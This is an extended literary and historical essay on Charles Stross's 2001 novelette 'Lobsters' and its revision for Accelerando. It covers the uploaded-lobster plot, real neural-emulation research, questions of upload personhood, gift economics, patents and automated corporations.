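# Charles Stross's "Lobsters": uploaded crustaceans and a pre-singularity economy

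## How "Lobsters" was written and what happens in it

"Lobsters" is a science fiction novelette by the British writer Charles Stross. The American magazine *Asimov's Science Fiction* published it in June 2001, and Stross reused it, with changes, as the first chapter of his novel *Accelerando* (2005). The story follows Manfred Macx, who gives inventions away for a living, through two days in Amsterdam during which software copies of spiny lobsters ask him to help them escape from humans. The plot raises three possibilities: that a copied nervous system might have a claim to rights, that a gift economy could outdo one based on sales once machines make goods cheap, and that growth in computing power could gradually take the world beyond human understanding.

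### The author and the dates

Stross had trained in both biology and computing. According to *Charles Stross* (2005), a profile and interview in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, he took a degree in pharmacy in 1986, qualified as a pharmacist a year later, and enrolled at Bradford University in 1989 to convert to computer science. He then worked as a technical author and programmer until 2000, when he began to write full time.

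In 1998 and 1999 Stross worked for Datacash, a British start-up that handled card payments over the internet. *Charlie Stross's autobiography*, the technology blog Boing Boing's extract from his twelve-part memoir, describes him as "stressed out for most of two years" and writing fiction as a "therapeutic distraction". One of the firm's partners, a French bank's subsidiary, ran servers that would process a card transaction and then lose the acknowledgement whenever the line between London and Paris failed. Stross has since said that his time at a fast-growing internet company first inspired the stories that became *Accelerando*.

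Stross was also trying to rescue a stalled career. In a 2003 interview excerpted on Boing Boing, he recalls realising in 1998 that he had sold one short story that year, a reprint. He set himself a goal of writing and selling four stories a year, and he wanted to get into well-known magazines such as *Asimov's*, which he did with "Lobsters".

Stross's accounts of when he wrote the story differ slightly. In the interview, he gives 1998 and early 1999. In *Toast*, a collection of his short fiction, Stross (2002) dates the story to the spring of 1999. In a May 2026 comment on the discussion site Hacker News, under the name cstross, he says 1998. By all three accounts, he wrote it about two years or more before it was published. The comment is less reliable on later dates, because in it he places the magazine publication in 2002 and the award shortlists in 2003. *Accelerando* (Stross, 2005) lists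 the June 2001 issue, and Boing Boing's *Lobsters online* (2002), posted that May, already describes the story as Hugo-nominated.

Members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on the Hugo. "Lobsters" was also a finalist for the Nebula, the American science fiction writers' prize, and runner-up for the Theodore Sturgeon award for short fiction. Fantastic Fiction's catalogue entry for *Lobsters* dates all three nominations to 2002. Audible's page for the audio recording dates the Nebula to 2003, so Stross may have remembered that one correctly.

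### Singularity and uploading in the 1990s

In the story, Stross takes for granted two ideas that circulated among programmers and science fiction readers in the 1990s. One is the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence makes change too fast and strange for people to predict. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the word in this sense with a 1993 essay, and Stross summarises the argument in the introduction to *Toast*. If somebody builds a program equal to a human mind, running it on a faster computer will make it faster than a human mind. Stross calls such a program weakly superhuman. It could design faster hardware for itself and research better kinds of mind until it became strongly superhuman, with thoughts as far beyond a person's as a person's are beyond a dog's. People could not forecast what would happen after that, because they can only project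 what their own minds can grasp, and minds with different limits would be driving progress.

Stross bases his date on the work of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who estimated the computing power of a human brain and when machines would match it. Writing in about 2000, Stross takes this to be about thirty years away. He adds that even a thousandfold error in the estimate would move the date by only seven or eight years. The shift would actually be twelve and a half years, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings and he gives fifteen months per doubling in the same introduction. He is still right that a very large error would cause only a modest delay if computing power keeps doubling, but the delay would be much longer if the doubling slowed.

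The other idea is uploading. An upload is a mind run as software, made by copying a nervous system neuron by neuron. Moravec had described a gradual transfer of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988), and in the story Manfred explains the steps of what he calls "the Moravec operation". A surgeon, presumably a robotic one, takes a single neuron and maps its synapses, the junctions through which it signals to other cells. Microelectrodes then replace the neuron and deliver the same outputs from a simulation of it. The surgeon repeats this until a working map of the whole brain runs in the simulator. The advantage of replacing one cell at a time is that the animal's behaviour should not change at any step, if each simulation is good enough.

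Both ideas assume that thinking is a kind of computation, as Stross admits. He compares the computer to the clockwork that people in the eighteenth century used to picture the universe, and says it may prove to be a powerful but limited metaphor. He unfairly cites the mathematician Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle as examples of people who believe in an immaterial soul, which neither of them argued for. Searle held that running a program, whatever it does, is not enough to produce understanding, and Penrose held that the brain depends on physics that no computer can simulate. Either view, if correct, would give reason to doubt that a lobster's mind could be uploaded, even if souls don't exist.

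### The plot

Stross gives no year, but Manfred remarks that the KGB, the Soviet security service, has been gone for more than twenty years, which puts the story after 2011. He has just arrived in Amsterdam and is drinking beer outside a brewery when a courier hands him a disposable phone. The caller, speaking with a heavy Russian accent, identifies itself as the organisation formerly known as "KGB dot RU" and asks for help defecting. It has taught itself English from *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street* because it fears the licences attached to commercial translation software. Manfred takes it for a leftover espionage program. He offers to post its state vector, the complete data describing an uploaded mind at one moment, to a public store where nobody could delete it. The caller is horrified: "Am not open source!" Manfred hangs up and throws the phone into a canal.

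Manfred lives on favours and hospitality instead of money, and that evening he goes to a bar to give away another idea. On the way, he sees news through his glasses that researchers in San Diego are uploading lobsters, beginning with the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of nerve cells that drives the animal's stomach. He pays no attention. At the bar he meets Bob Franklin, an investor with an interest in space, and Annette Dimarcos, who works in marketing for the European rocket company Arianespace. He tells them that sending people to Mars is idiotic and that it would be more sensible to take the planets apart and turn them into computers. Franklin finds this rather long-term, and Manfred has a nearer-term proposal for him, which is to build factories in space that make copies of themselves.

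While Manfred sleeps, his metacortex, the cloud of software agents that does part of his thinking, keeps working through his glasses. In the morning he finds a box outside the bedroom door containing a dead kitten with its brain removed, the latest of several he has received. Pamela is downstairs at breakfast. She broke off their engagement six months earlier and now works for the Internal Revenue Service. She tells him that he owes the government $12,362,916.51.

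Pamela tells Manfred that nobody expects him to pay the bill, which is roughly what he would owe if he came home, founded a company and charged for his work. She complains that a large generation is retiring and the treasury is empty while he uses his talent to make foreigners rich. Manfred answers that scarcity will be over within a decade. She compares his singularity to Y2K, the computer failure that many people expected at the start of 2000 and that mostly didn't happen. She is also in the city for a tax settlement with Jim Bezier, a rich exile who made his money in "neurodynamics".

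The caller tries again by text message, and Manfred traces the messages to an address belonging to the Moscow Windows NT User Group. The senders are uploads of *Panulirus interruptus*, the California spiny lobster, which have escaped from a cluster of processors at Bezier's company. They absorbed an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from stored knowledge, and used it to become self-aware and reach the internet, where they broke into the user group's web server. They explain that their reason for defecting is biological, and that they want to get away from humans and the coming singularity and go to the ocean. Stross deliberately makes them unimpressive, "a dim-witted collective of huddling crustaceans" in a situation far beyond their abilities. Manfred feels sorry for them and reflects that one day he will be in the same position.

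That afternoon he finds Pamela in the same bar, and she tells him that their engagement was only ever on hold. Franklin joins them with a problem. His engineers think they can build the self-copying factory on a comet, but a radio signal would take minutes to reach it, so nobody on Earth could steer it. The trip would last fifty years, and a human crew would cost far too much. Manfred suggests using the lobsters as the crew, since they want a home away from people. As insurance, he wants time on the network of antennas that tracks distant spacecraft, to beam a copy of the lobsters towards the Andromeda galaxy, where astronomers in the story have found signs of vast alien computers.

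Pamela lets slip that Bezier has an incurable brain tumour, which explains his interest in uploading, and that he has moved on to cats and hopes to trade their uploads to the Pentagon as bomb guidance systems. Franklin assumes he will buy the lobsters from Bezier as intellectual property. Manfred refuses, arguing that how people treat these uploads will decide how they treat human ones. He has already patented the use of lobster-derived pilots in spacecraft and signed the rights over to a foundation, so Franklin must offer the lobsters an employment contract or drop the scheme. Franklin agrees to talk to them. Nobody signs anything, and Stross shows the lobsters in space only in later stories.

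In the much darker last scene, Pamela comes to Manfred's hotel room that evening, restrains him, and conceives a child without his consent. He had told her at breakfast that he did not want children. She orders him to sign a marriage licence the next morning or hear from her lawyers. When he asks why she did it this way, she tells him, in the novel's wording, "It's all about property rights." She says she was not going to lose him to lobsters or uploaded kittens, so she took what was hers first. Pamela claims Manfred as property only hours after he stopped Franklin from buying a mind. On her way out she leaves another boxed kitten at his door.

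### One story becomes nine

Stross planned "Lobsters" as a single story, but he told Locus that it "seemed to demand a sequel", and that halfway through the sequel he had the "insane idea" of a trilogy of trilogies covering three generations. The work took five years. *Asimov's* printed the nine stories between June 2001 and December 2004. Three centre on Manfred, three on his and Pamela's daughter Amber, and three on Amber's son Sirhan. The novel gathers them into three parts, and "Lobsters" opens the part titled "Slow Takeoff".

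Stross estimated in Locus that the novel differs from the magazine stories by about 10%. The difference matters for "Lobsters" because readers online most often find the novel's text, which Stross released free under a Creative Commons licence in 2005. The magazine's website carried only an excerpt, as a reader noted in *Charles Stross Interview*, a July 2002 discussion on the technology news site Slashdot. An earlier text survives in the collection *Toast*, which the free e-book catalogue Unglue.it also lists under a Creative Commons licence. Stross describes this version as the original, "tweaked slightly for 2000-era technologies", so it is close to what *Asimov's* printed, though perhaps not identical. The opening paragraph that Boing Boing quoted in May 2002 agrees with the *Toast* version. In both, Manfred sends a photograph to his "website", which became a "weblog" in the novel.

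Other changes bear more directly on the story's ideas:

| Passage | Stross, *Toast* | Stross, *Accelerando* |
|---|---|---|
| Why Franklin cannot send an AI as crew | It would go mad for lack of information | Nobody could write one good enough within the decade |
| Franklin's objection to the lobsters' rights | They are only software | They are only software, and a ten-million-neuron network may not be sentient |
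| Pamela's reply about the uploaded cats | "But they're only uploads" | She adds that one could run them again on other hardware, so killing them hardly counts |
| The crowd in the bar | Jet-lagged internet entrepreneurs | The same, with American political exiles and draft dodgers |
| Pamela's explanation at the end | "property rights" | "It's all about property rights" |

The exiles and draft dodgers reflect the years after the attacks of September 2001. The revisions about AI are easier to miss. In the early text, Franklin does not question whether the lobsters are sentient, and he talks as if a capable AI were available but unsuited to a long, lonely voyage. By 2005, Stross had made him doubt both the lobsters' sentience and the availability of a capable AI.

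## The uploaded lobsters and their claim to be treated as persons

### How the lobsters came to exist

Readers must piece together the lobsters' history from a line of news, a garbled exchange of text messages and some talk in a bar, because Stross never shows anyone creating them. Researchers began with the stomatogastric ganglion, the stomach's nerve cluster, and continued the Moravec operation until it covered the whole brain. The lobsters say the "noise of billion chewing stomachs" woke them on Bezier's processors, which suggests the company was running the stomach circuit many times over. That may also be why they call themselves "me-we".

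A copied lobster would not know how to read or type. The lobsters had a "lexical engine" for handling words, besides the expert system that got them onto the internet and into the Moscow web server. To learn English, they started up a neural network of a billion nodes, a hundred times the ten million neurons that Franklin attributes to them. Most of the machinery that produces their sentences was therefore not copied from lobsters. In "Tourist", the third chapter of *Accelerando*, Stross describes them as living "in wobbly symbiosis with elderly expert systems".

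The lobsters' plea for help is hard to interpret because the words come from the added software, and only the motive, a wish to swim away, looks like an animal's. Stross uses this mixture for comedy, explaining that they are hazy about dry land but grasp the idea of a can opener at once. Their conversation can't show whether they feel anything, because a good enough language program could produce the same sentences without an uploaded lobster.

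### The research in San Diego

Stross took the idea from real research. Gregory Mone reports in *Is Science Fiction About to Go Blind?* (Popular Science, 2004) that Stross had read an article about scientists at the University of California, San Diego, who had built a working electronic version of a small part of a spiny lobster's brain. Stross could not find the article again, and Mone wondered whether he was embellishing. Mone found the team, led by the physicist Henry Abarbanel and the biologist Allen Selverston, and Stross confirmed it was the right one. Abarbanel was excited to have inspired a novel but puzzled that he could find no specific reference to his work in it.

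It is unclear which article Stross read. UCSD (1999) announced the team's main result in a press release on 7 October 1999, but by his own accounts Stross had finished the story by then. He may have seen an earlier report, or he may have added the line about San Diego before the magazine printed the story in 2001. *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons* (Pinto, Varona and colleagues, 2000) names the same species as the story, *Panulirus interruptus*, but it appeared even later than the press release.

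In the experiment that UCSD announced, the team worked on a circuit of 14 lobster neurons that controls the rhythm of food leaving the stomach. They removed some of the cells, which upset the rhythm, then connected an electronic neuron to the remaining cells, and the rhythm returned to normal. The electronic neuron contained $7.50 worth of parts from Radio Shack. It could be this simple because the team found that they had to control only three variables, whereas a detailed biological description would have hundreds. Abarbanel and Selverston explain that the electronic circuit implements three differential equations, which describe how the cell's activity changes from moment to moment. Pinto and colleagues used a version with four equations.

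The team's next step was to replace the other neurons one at a time, which is very close to the Moravec operation. Mone reports that they had simulated all 14 by 2004. Selverston had needed 25 years to understand the circuit, and he and his colleagues took two more to re-create it. Abarbanel still had "no doubt" that somebody would eventually upload a human mind, though he was prepared to wait 500 years.

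The electronic neurons imitate the rhythm of the cells but leave out most of what happens inside them. This is enough for a stomach, which only has to move food, but it may not be enough for a mind, because different mechanisms can produce the same rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder showed this in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004) by simulating more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of one of the ganglion's circuits. Widely different combinations of cell properties and synapse strengths gave almost identical activity. An engineer could therefore match a lobster's behaviour without reproducing its nervous system, and if feelings depend on the mechanism, the result might not feel what the lobster felt.

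The real circuits are also tiny. The whole ganglion has approximately 30 neurons, according to Tuthill's *Profound rumblings from the bowels of the lobster* (2018). *Neural mechanisms underlying the generation of the lobster gastric mill motor pattern* (2009) reports 11 neurons in the part that works the gastric mill, the teeth inside the stomach.

| Nervous system or circuit | Neurons |
|---|---|
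| Lobster gastric mill circuit | 11 |
| Circuit in the UCSD experiment | 14 |
| Whole stomatogastric ganglion | about 30 |
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 |
| Whole lobster (usual estimate) | about 100,000 |
| Fruit fly brain | about 139,000 |
| Franklin's estimate for the uploads | 10 million |
| Human brain | about 86 billion |

Franklin's figure is about a hundred times too large for one lobster. It would be roughly right for a collective of a hundred lobsters or for the brain of one adult zebrafish.

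### Why the lobsters refuse to be copied

Manfred's offer on the telephone would have made the lobsters almost impossible to kill, because nobody could delete every copy of them once thousands of strangers held one. In *Toast* he proposes to post their state vector "to Eternity", and in the novel he suggests file-sharing networks, where people who download a file also pass it on. The lobsters give a reason for refusing only in the novel: "Not want lose autonomy!"

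Anyone who has an upload's state vector can run it, decide what it perceives, what work it does and when it stops, and edit or copy it. The original lobsters would have no way of finding out, and they could not change their minds, because the protection against their enemies would also stop them from withdrawing the file. They had just escaped from a company that ran them for its own purposes, and Manfred was proposing to let anybody do the same. They want to survive only if they can decide where and on what terms they run.

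### The argument in the bar

When Manfred defends the lobsters to Franklin and Pamela, he first asserts, without evidence, that they are sentient. He then turns to the cats that Bezier hopes to give the Pentagon in place of tax. Software inside each bomb would make the target look like a mouse or a bird so that the cat steered towards it. The idea has a precedent in the Second World War, when the psychologist B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to guide bombs by pecking at an image of the target, although the American military never used them.

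Manfred asks Pamela how she would like to wake up a thousand times inside a bomb, deceived about what she was chasing, and die each time. He expects nobody will let the uploaded kittens run otherwise, because they would grow into intelligent, solitary killers. They would be prisoners under a permanent death sentence. Manfred also keeps receiving dead kittens. He suspects somebody stole their neural maps for an uploading experiment, so they may come from the same research.

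Pamela answers that the cats are software. Someone could start them again on other hardware, such as Manfred's robot cat Aineko, so the argument about killing doesn't really apply. This is a good reply if death is bad only because it destroys something irreplaceable, since the file survives every explosion. But it doesn't answer the rest of Manfred's complaint, because if the kittens feel fear, each restart inflicts it again. Each restart would also discard whatever the destroyed copy had experienced since the file was saved.

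She also argues that Bezier's tax bill of thirty million dollars would keep a hundred pensioners in nursing homes for the rest of their lives. Manfred replies only that people should give up this kind of utilitarian reasoning, which weighs total benefits against total harms, before it is used against them.

Franklin objects that the lobsters are "just software" too. He adds that he isn't sure they are sentient, because they amount to ten million neurons attached to a syntax engine and a poor knowledge base. "That's what they'll say about you, Bob," Manfred tells him. He explains that he is less concerned with making lobsters the equals of humans than with what will happen to other uploads if nobody treats lobsters as people. He knows of six more companies working on uploading, and none of them is thinking about the legal status of what it makes. Spelled out, his argument runs like this:

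1. Companies will be uploading humans within a few years.
2. Courts and businesses will treat later uploads as they treated the earliest ones.
3. If Franklin may buy the lobsters, it is because they are software.
4. An uploaded human will also be software.
5. So if Franklin may buy the lobsters, somebody else may one day buy Franklin.

None of these steps involves feelings, so the argument could work even if the lobsters have none. It would then give people a selfish reason to protect the lobsters, rather like Immanuel Kant's view that people should be kind to animals because cruelty hardens people towards one another.

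But the precedent argument depends on Franklin's reason for buying the lobsters. Suppose he says that he may own these uploads because they feel nothing, whereas human uploads probably would feel something. A court could accept that without putting human uploads at risk, since judges regularly decline to follow an earlier decision when the facts behind it were different. Franklin hints at this reason when he mentions ten million neurons, but Manfred responds as if he had only repeated that the lobsters are software. In *Toast*, where that is Franklin's whole objection, the precedent argument answers it. Stross added the doubt about sentience for the novel, and Manfred doesn't answer this better objection.

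A precedent in the lobsters' favour would also carry risks. If software that feels nothing can be a person in law, a company could create as many persons as it liked by copying a file, and then have them vote or hold its assets. Manfred would do better to argue from uncertainty. Nobody in the bar knows whether the lobsters feel anything, and the firms best placed to test future human uploads would profit from finding that the uploads feel nothing. It seems reasonable to give doubtful cases some protection before firms reach that finding, but this doesn't show that Manfred is right to count the lobsters as full citizens.

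### The employment contract

Manfred's patent on lobster pilots lets him insist on an employment contract instead of a sale. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, so Franklin could own every copy of the lobsters and still have no right to use them as pilots.

The scheme has legal gaps. The foundation that now holds the patent decides who may use the idea, and since it wants infrastructure free of obligations, it seems more likely to let Franklin go ahead than to impose terms on him. The patent also doesn't affect Bezier's claim to the lobsters. If he sued to get them back, a court would have to decide whether they were persons before it could decide whether their contract was valid.

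The contract could still change how people treat uploads before any court rules. An employer can only hire somebody who can accept or refuse, so Franklin would have to deal with the lobsters as a party to the agreement, and other companies could follow his example. Both sides get something they need, but Stross mentions no wages or right to resign, and the lobsters have little bargaining power because their only other home is a hijacked web server. The deal does not change the uploaded cats' situation.

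Manfred's plan to beam a copy of the lobsters towards Andromeda seems at odds with their fear of being copied. He asks Franklin for enough time to transmit "a couple of gigabytes". At Franklin's figure of ten million neurons, that is about 200 bytes per neuron, enough to list some fifty connections at four bytes each. The broadcast would protect the lobsters against disaster in the solar system, but anybody along the way could record and run it. In "Tourist", a signal that Manfred takes for a reply arrives within nine years, from less than three light-years away. The lobsters' worry about losing control of their copies proves justified two chapters later, in "Router", when a gang of alien swindlers appears in bodies modelled on the broadcast lobsters.

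The warning to Franklin also comes true. By the time of "Tourist", Franklin has died of a brain tumour, and his followers take turns running a partial upload of him in their own heads. Manfred is now working for an Italian politician, Gianni Vittoria, who wants an Equal Rights Amendment that would let all "sapients" vote and own property. Gianni traces the campaign back to Manfred's work on "crustacean rights" and fears a future in which copyright rather than civil rights covers uploads. He offers Franklin's upload the right to run its own affairs again, as if Franklin were alive.

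Franklin's followers still oppose the amendment. They complain that it assumes one mind per person, and ask whether a group mind should have one vote or one for each body. They compare the plan to nineteenth-century proposals to give the vote only to the wives of landowners. Manfred concedes that the law needs a new idea of what a person is that can handle both people who leave group minds and uploads that are stopped and later restarted. The lobster contract avoided these questions because Franklin only had to decide whether to hire a crew, and nobody asked how many lobsters there were.

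### Brain emulation and the law in 2026

A wiring diagram of a nervous system leaves out a lot, as research on the roundworm *C. elegans* shows. *The structure of the nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White et al., 1986) mapped the connections among the worm's 302 neurons, and researchers have been trying to simulate the animal ever since. The map shows which cells connect but not how strongly, or how a signal changes along the way. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how the others responded. The signals often travelled differently than the anatomy would predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch.

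In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. That is more neurons than a lobster has in its whole body. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned most of this map into a running simulation in which every neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. The model correctly predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar and which make the fly extend its mouthparts. It does not learn, and it represents the species' wiring more than what one fly knew. By the story's standard it lacks a state vector, because the map does not include what each cell was doing when the fly died. Crustacean research has stayed mostly with the small circuits of the ganglion, so a lobster is still harder to simulate than a fly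 even though it has fewer neurons.

Living lobsters have more legal protection than uploaded ones would. Britain's Parliament recognised decapod crustaceans, the group that includes lobsters, as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, after Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the government. The Act provides for a committee to report on whether ministers have considered animal welfare when making policy, but it gives lobsters no rights and does not ban boiling them alive. Since 2018, Switzerland has required cooks to stun lobsters before boiling them. Two American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Idaho's law also denies personhood to nonhuman animals, so it would exclude an uploaded lobster whether the lobster counted as an AI or an animal. The lobsters could not have filed Manfred's patent for themselves in Britain,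 where the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that only a human being can be an inventor under patent law.

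## An economy of gifts, automated companies and software agents

### How Manfred lives without money

Manfred charges nothing for arranging the lobsters' contract or for his other ideas. He invents things that sound absurd but would work, patents them and gives the rights to a foundation, and other people make fortunes from them. In return, the people he has helped provide for him. A consumer protection group pays for his hotel suite in Amsterdam, a Scottish band has bought him a public transport pass, and six national airlines let him fly as if he worked for them. When he tries to buy Pamela a present, the shop refuses his money because he once gave expert testimony in a lawsuit about pornography and free speech.

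Most of these gifts still cost somebody money. Manfred rarely uses money himself, but he depends on people who do. In "Troubadour", the second chapter of *Accelerando*, set three years later, the politician Gianni Vittoria compares him to a medieval troubadour who has found favour with the aristocracy. The comparison suits him, but it also suggests a limit, because patrons can support a few talented people even if not everybody could live that way.

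### The word "agalmic" and the programmers' gift culture

Manfred tells Pamela that he is working for "the agalmic future". In an agalmic economy, people give away goods that are not scarce, and reputation and favours replace payment. Robert Levin, who ran a chat network for free-software projects, coined the word from the Greek *agalma*, which can mean a pleasing gift. Slashdot readers argued over his essay in a thread of 2 April 1999, misspelled *Algamics* in the headline. Stross dates "Lobsters" to 1998 or the spring of 1999, so he could have found the word in that thread just as he was finishing the story, but he may have met it elsewhere.

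In the thread, Levin explained the idea by comparing a toaster with a program. If he sells you a toaster for $20, he no longer has the toaster and you no longer have the $20. If he gives you a program, he still has it, and if you send him a correction, you still have that too. Several readers objected that ordinary trade also benefits both sides, because a person who pays a dollar for a comic book wants the comic more than the dollar. Levin agreed that trade can benefit both people, but his point was that each object traded has to leave somebody's hands, whereas copying a program takes nothing from its owner. He also denied that agalmic exchange was charity, since people could take part for thoroughly selfish reasons.

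In *Homesteading the Noosphere* (1998), Eric Raymond, a programmer and open-source advocate, had already offered a different explanation of why programmers give their work away. He argued that they belong to a gift culture, in which people gain status from what they give away rather than what they control. He compared them to the Kwakiutl chiefs of the Pacific Northwest, who held feasts to give away their wealth. Programmers had enough disk space, bandwidth and computing power, so they competed only for each other's respect. This explained their strong taboo against removing a contributor's name from a project's history.

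Levin rejected the comparison. Raymond thought gift cultures arose where people had plenty to live on, but Levin said the ones he knew of had been as short of goods as any modern economy. He thought the new development was technology that made some goods plentiful.

Manfred's life fits Raymond's account of status, but Manfred is unusual. Raymond says that a programmer's reputation occasionally leads to a job offer, a consulting contract or a book deal, but that these benefits are "rare and marginal" for most programmers. Manfred's reputation provides his food, travel and lodging. This works because he is famous, and only a few people can be famous.

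In "Troubadour", Stross makes reputation more like money. Internet servers give people and companies a publicly traded score, and Manfred's is about thirty points above IBM's. He expects to lose ten points as payment for a smuggled suitcase. He then loses twenty points in two hours because confidence in the whole market falls. A reputation that people can trade is also subject to bubbles and crashes, so living on it may be no safer than living on savings.

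### The tax bill

The Internal Revenue Service investigates Manfred continuously because it can't believe that anybody could live as he does without racketeering. American law would partly support its claim, since the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and counts payment in goods or services as income. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the tax on a Cadillac that a businessman had received in return for the names of possible customers, because the giver was rewarding useful help rather than acting out of disinterested generosity. Manfred's hotel suites look like much the same kind of reward.

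The $12,362,916.51 bill roughly matches the tax on a company Manfred never started, and is not for hotel suites. The government can't normally tax people on income they chose not to earn. Pamela later says he is also depriving his future children of six million dollars of net income. If that is what he would have left after tax, the government would be taking about two thirds of his earnings.

Pamela's moral case is much better than her legal one. She says every tax dollar raised east of the Mississippi goes to interest on the national debt. Within ten years, about 30% of Americans will be retired or left jobless by the decline of the computer industry. The previous generation ruined the public schools and sent office jobs abroad, so there are too few skilled workers to support everyone else. Manfred could help more than almost anybody, yet he gives profitable ideas to European and Vietnamese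 firms that compete with the remaining taxpayers. If the country got its debt under control, it could afford to work on ageing and the environment, which Manfred presumably also cares about.

Manfred answers that he works "for the betterment of everybody" and sees no reason to put one country first. An idea he gives away can help anyone who uses it, and the people who get rich from it can pay tax where they live. He also resents the tax service for accusing him of a huge billing fraud when he was sixteen, and he refuses to start charging just to balance its books.

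He could do a lot of good while charging, though. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators keep about 2% of the value their innovations create, and that most of the rest goes to consumers. By that estimate, Manfred could collect fees, pay his taxes and still leave the world nearly all the benefit. Fees would put off some users, and he would have to spend time running a business. Those drawbacks seem small beside the pensions Pamela describes, unless he is right that money is about to stop mattering.

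### What stays scarce

Linux Today's *The Marginalization of Scarcity*, an extract from an essay probably also by Levin, gives the reasoning behind Manfred's ten-year forecast for the end of scarcity. If technology keeps making something cheaper, people eventually stop treating it as an economic good, and according to the essay, this will happen to more and more material things.

In the story, scarcity has already ended for software and is beginning to end for manufactured objects. Manfred's hotel room, for example, has a 3D printer. But server time, bandwidth and attention are still scarce. When five million people visit his website at once, Manfred's first thought is to buy more server time. Franklin objects that the antennas that track spacecraft would need days to send a couple of gigabytes. To keep up with the world, Manfred has to take in more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes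 of sound and video every day, and he is still six hours behind when he wakes up.

Care for old people is the hardest case for him. A lifetime place in a nursing home costs $300,000 by Pamela's figures for Bezier's tax bill, so Manfred's own bill would pay for about forty-one pensioners. One reader on Slashdot argued that Levin's economy could never fully arrive because time would always be scarce, and nursing takes a lot of other people's time. Capable robots could change that, but Stross hasn't introduced them by "Troubadour", which is set nearly a third of the way through Manfred's decade. In that story, European governments are subsidising babies in the hope of raising more carers, and Manfred needs a fortune to settle his divorce.

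Gianni has a more careful plan for ending scarcity. He wants to make goods free one at a time, the way air is, and he thinks uploads should not have to pay for computing. He expects the economy to grow by more than 20% a year, which would make it six times larger in a decade. That would be more than enough to pay for Pamela's pensioners, but only if governments could tax some of the growth or persuade people like Manfred to give them some of it.

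### Patents and licences

Ideas are the easiest goods to make free because anybody can copy them. Intellectual property law deliberately makes them scarce by penalising copying, as Levin complains in the thread. Manfred uses the same law to keep ideas free. Once he has patented an invention and given it to the Free Intellect Foundation, no company can patent it and charge for it. He could usually achieve that by publishing the idea, but a patent also lets its holder refuse permission to use the invention, which gave him his power over Franklin. Free-software licences similarly use copyright to let people copy a program on condition that they pass on the same freedom.

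Two of Manfred's patents are jokes about how far the patent system could go. One covers the business practice of moving an internet company to a country with weak intellectual property law. The other covers using genetic algorithms to patent everything they can derive from a description of a problem. A genetic algorithm produces many candidate designs, keeps the ones that score best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Manfred can therefore claim "the set of all possible better mousetraps" instead of a single design.

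Stross's joke was timely, because an American appeals court had confirmed in 1998, in *State Street Bank v. Signature Financial*, that companies could patent methods of doing business. In 2014 the Supreme Court made such patents much harder to get. The mousetrap patents would also face a problem today, because American law requires a human inventor who has formed a definite idea of the complete invention, and Manfred can't have done that for a million designs he has never looked at. It would be easier to publish the designs so that nobody else could patent them. The artist Alexander Reben began doing this in 2016 with a program that generates descriptions of inventions.

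As software, the lobsters could face intellectual property claims themselves. They tell Manfred that restrictive software licences have "badly burned" them before, and they worry that the children's programmes they learned English from contain hidden markers that would identify the source. Some of their bad grammar is deliberate, meant to disguise any such markers. They note that a human never has to worry about a cereal company repossessing his intestine because he digested unlicensed food with it. A program's knowledge and its way of thinking may be the same file, so a claim against one could become a claim against the other.

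A recent lawsuit suggests that the lobsters are worrying about the wrong step. Three authors sued Anthropic for using their books to train its Claude models. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, which needs no permission, but that the company had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. It did not have to give up any of its models. By the same reasoning, the lobsters could lawfully learn English from *Sesame Street* but might owe its makers money for downloading it.

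### Companies without people

The lobsters fear corporate lawyers, but some companies in the story have automated theirs. A court has broken up Microsoft, and the new firms, the "Baby Bills", use software to create subsidiaries, sell shares in them and swap ownership. They do this so quickly that by the time the government serves a tax demand, the targeted company no longer exists, even though the same people are still writing the same software in the same offices in Mumbai. Stross compares these exchanges to bacteria swapping plasmids, which are small loops of DNA.

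The joke was topical, because a judge ordered Microsoft's break-up in June 2000, and an appeals court overturned the order in the same month that *Asimov's* published the story. The trick works because a tax demand is addressed to a legal person, and a company can stop being one while its staff carry on working. Real courts can pursue whoever received the assets of a company that vanished to avoid a debt, but this takes months, and the Baby Bills would have moved the assets again by then.

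In the sequel "Troubadour", Manfred has more than sixteen thousand companies of his own. Each has three other companies as directors and is a director of three more. When a lawyer telephones to ask who runs one of them, Manfred lists its president, secretary and chair, all companies with numbers for names, and adds that its regulations are "written in Python", a programming language. Stross later says they run on a language Manfred invented. The directors send each company instructions, including orders to pass instructions on, so the group behaves like a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its neighbours' states. Some of the companies hold patents and trade. Together the companies calculate how to distribute resources, as Soviet planners tried to do by hand.

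Manfred hopes to offer this system to Italy, but Gianni rejects it. Gianni accepts that computers could now allocate goods with less waste than a market. But he objects that people hate being forced to do things, even things that are good for them, and that a company with no humans in it must not direct human activities. Manfred replies that the market is also an abstract machine, and a bad one. This is fair, but a person can at least turn down an offer in a market, and Manfred doesn't explain how anyone would turn down the plan.

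His companies are also vulnerable to automated lawsuits, which Pamela's lawyer sends one every sixteen seconds. Some allege wrongful dismissal by companies that have never employed anyone. Even baseless suits are a burden, because somebody has to answer each one. Annette, who has become Manfred's lover, sees that companies without employees still need a manager, and asks for the job.

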